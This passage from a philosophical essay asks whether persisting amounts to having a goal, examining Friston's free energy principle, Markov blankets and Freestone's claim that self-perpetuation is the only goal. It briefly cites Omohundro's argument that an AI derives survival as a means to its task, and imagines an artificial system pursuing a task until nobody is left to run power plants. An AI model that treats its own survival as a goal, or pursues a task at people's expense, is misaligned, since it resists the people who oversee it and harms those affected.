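The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed a more general theory, the *free energy principle*, in which persisting is closely tied to having preferences. It starts from the fact that a persisting system spends most of its time in a small range of states. A fish is usually in water, and a human body is usually near 37 degrees. One can therefore give each observation o a probability p(o) for that kind of system, and define the observation's *surprise* as −ln p(o).

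If an office is between 18 and 22 degrees for 98 percent of the time, finding it in that range has a surprise of −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, while finding it outside the range has a surprise of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. To keep its average surprise low, a system has to stay in its usual states or get back to them quickly.

The system cannot usually calculate surprise directly, so Friston has it minimise a quantity that is never smaller:

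F = −ln p(o) + (the error in the system's guess about hidden causes).

The *variational free energy*, F, includes an error term, which is a statistical measure of how far the system's guess is from the best one available. This term is never negative. A system can lower F by improving its guess or by acting to bring about the observations it expects. For example, a person who expects a body temperature of 37 degrees and feels cold can put on a coat.

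Friston then treats ln p(o) as a measure of preference. The more probable an observation is for this kind of system, the more the system prefers it. Since p describes the states in which such systems persist, anything that keeps itself going acts as if it preferred to do so.

Critics asked why an animal that acts to minimize surprise does not stay in a dark, quiet room, where hardly anything would surprise it. Friston and his colleagues answered that the room itself would be very surprising for an animal whose kind normally finds food and company. This answer works only if surprise is measured against what is normal for the animal's kind, not against the animal's own history. Otherwise, a mouse that had spent its life in a dark room would prefer the dark.

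The answer also requires someone to decide which kind a thing belongs to. If the boiler breaks and the building cools to 9 degrees, that temperature is surprising for a heated office but ordinary for a building without heating. If p is based on what this building actually does, the goal drifts down to 9 degrees and the building can no longer miss it. If p is based on what heated offices are supposed to do, the goal was assumed before the mathematics began.

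The boundary of the system raises a similar problem. Friston marks it with a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that statistically separates the inside from the outside. For example, once we know the thermostat's sensor reading and switch position, learning more about the room may tell us nothing more about the thermostat's circuits. In "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and three co-authors objected that this separation belongs to a model. Showing that it is also the real boundary of an organism requires further arguments that the mathematics does not supply.

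López-Díaz and Gershenson cite this criticism in support of a broader one. Pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have descriptions in terms of the states they usually occupy, but these descriptions don't show which systems rebuild their own organisation, or would fall apart if they stopped doing so. López-Díaz and Gershenson still use the mathematics as a modelling tool, but only after other evidence has established that a system maintains itself. That order seems right, because the principle by itself treats persistence as evidence of a preference for persisting, and a pendulum that swings for an hour persists, as a mouse does.

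### The claim that there is only one goal

Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, goes further than Friston and reverses Omohundro's argument. Omohundro started from a task, such as chess, and derived survival as a means to it. Freestone regards survival, or self-perpetuation, as the final goal and every task as a means to it. His example is bacteria that live in the light organ of a Hawaiian squid. They glow only when they detect enough of a signalling substance to indicate that many others are nearby. Their light hides the squid's silhouette at night, and they get sugar in return. Freestone argues that it would be odd to regard their survival as a by-product of their glowing.

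His general argument is that a system can keep itself going without pursuing anything else, but can't pursue anything else without keeping itself going. Whatever fails to keep itself going disappears, along with its other goals. Freestone admits that this is a tautology and adds that it is hard to deny. (He also thinks that, strictly speaking, nothing has goals, and that self-perpetuation merely deserves the name more than anything else does.)

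The premise is true, but it describes a precondition rather than a goal. A van needs fuel to reach Sarajevo, and it can burn fuel without going there, but fuel is not the destination. A system also has to last only long enough to achieve its goal. The company that closes for 15 units has to exist until it signs the contract, but surviving after that adds nothing to the profit it wanted.

Natural selection does not establish that self-maintenance is a goal either. It explains why the organisms around us are mostly good at surviving and reproducing, since the others left few descendants. But the cause of a tendency need not be its goal. A reader of Freestone's essay pointed out that many people want sex and don't want children. Freestone replied that if enough people behaved this way, humanity would start to disappear. That may be true, but it would not show that those people had wanted children.

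Freestone himself gives further counterexamples. A parasite can become so virulent that it destroys its host and itself. He also imagines an artificial system that pursues some task until nobody is left to run the power plants, and then shuts down. It would have affected the world before then, and assuming "it was trying to survive" would have been a poor way to predict what it did.

It is also unclear *what* perpetuates itself. In a footnote, Freestone suggests that it is the body during an organism's lifetime and the genes in the long run. The two can conflict, as in salmon that die after spawning. If the salmon succeeds because its genes continue, it has given up one kind of self-perpetuation for another, so there are two candidates for what is supposed to be the only goal.

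### A flame, a bacterium and a committee

Each definition can be tested by whether it makes self-maintenance a goal of the system or merely something the system does. The answers for a candle flame, a bacterium and the committee that has already built its bridge are below.

| Definition of a goal | Candle flame | Bacterium | Committee after the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference value that feedback restores | No | No, it corrects narrower things | Only if it monitors threats to itself |
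| Luhmann's preferred difference between present and future | No | Only in an observer's description | Yes, if its decisions presuppose that it should continue |
| A final preference | No | No, unless behaviour alone counts as preference | Only if it would give up other ends to continue |
| The condition of a closed, self-producing network | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful |
| Self-maintenance with adaptivity | No | Yes | Yes, if it acts when threatened |
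| An effect favoured by past selection | No | No, its traits have functions | No, unless groups copied habits that helped earlier ones last |
| The states of low surprise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freestone's self-perpetuation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maturana and Varela would answer "no" throughout, because for them a purpose is only ever part of an observer's description.

The definitions differ most over the flame. It bends in a draught and straightens again, which might make it one of Ackoff's state-maintaining systems, but he thought those had no goals. Most of the other definitions require something the flame lacks, such as a measured error, a self-made boundary or a change of behaviour under threat. The two that include the flame do so because it lasts for a while, but a stone lasts longer and so meets that standard better.

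Everyone can accept that the bacterium rebuilds itself and dies if it stops. The disagreement is mostly about how to get from this fact to a standard that would count as its goal. Mossio and Bich take continued existence as the goal because the cell's parts exist only through one another. A feedback theorist looks for quantities that the cell measures and finds several, but existence is not among them. López-Díaz and Gershenson come close to both views when they require that the cell's activity favour its viability, which an experimenter can check by changing the sugar and measuring how long cells live. The experiment would show that the bacterium tends to keep itself alive, but whether to call this its goal depends on whether a goal has to be something the system itself registers.

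The committee has so many conditional entries because "it survived" can describe several different histories. Its members may meet every month out of habit and never discuss whether to stop. On Luhmann's later account, this is only one communication leading to another. If instead the town threatens to withdraw its grant and the committee responds by looking for a second bridge to build, the committee is making decisions to avoid its own end. Survival is then a goal, though perhaps only as a means to building bridges.

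The town could test whether the committee values survival for its own sake by offering to merge it into the roads department, with a larger budget for bridges than the committee has ever had. A committee that wants bridges should accept. If it refuses and records no reason except that it would cease to exist, it has made survival a final goal, at least in that decision. The minutes might also show that the refusal was proposed by the secretary, whose salary would have ended with the committee, so the decision may partly reflect the secretary's own interests.
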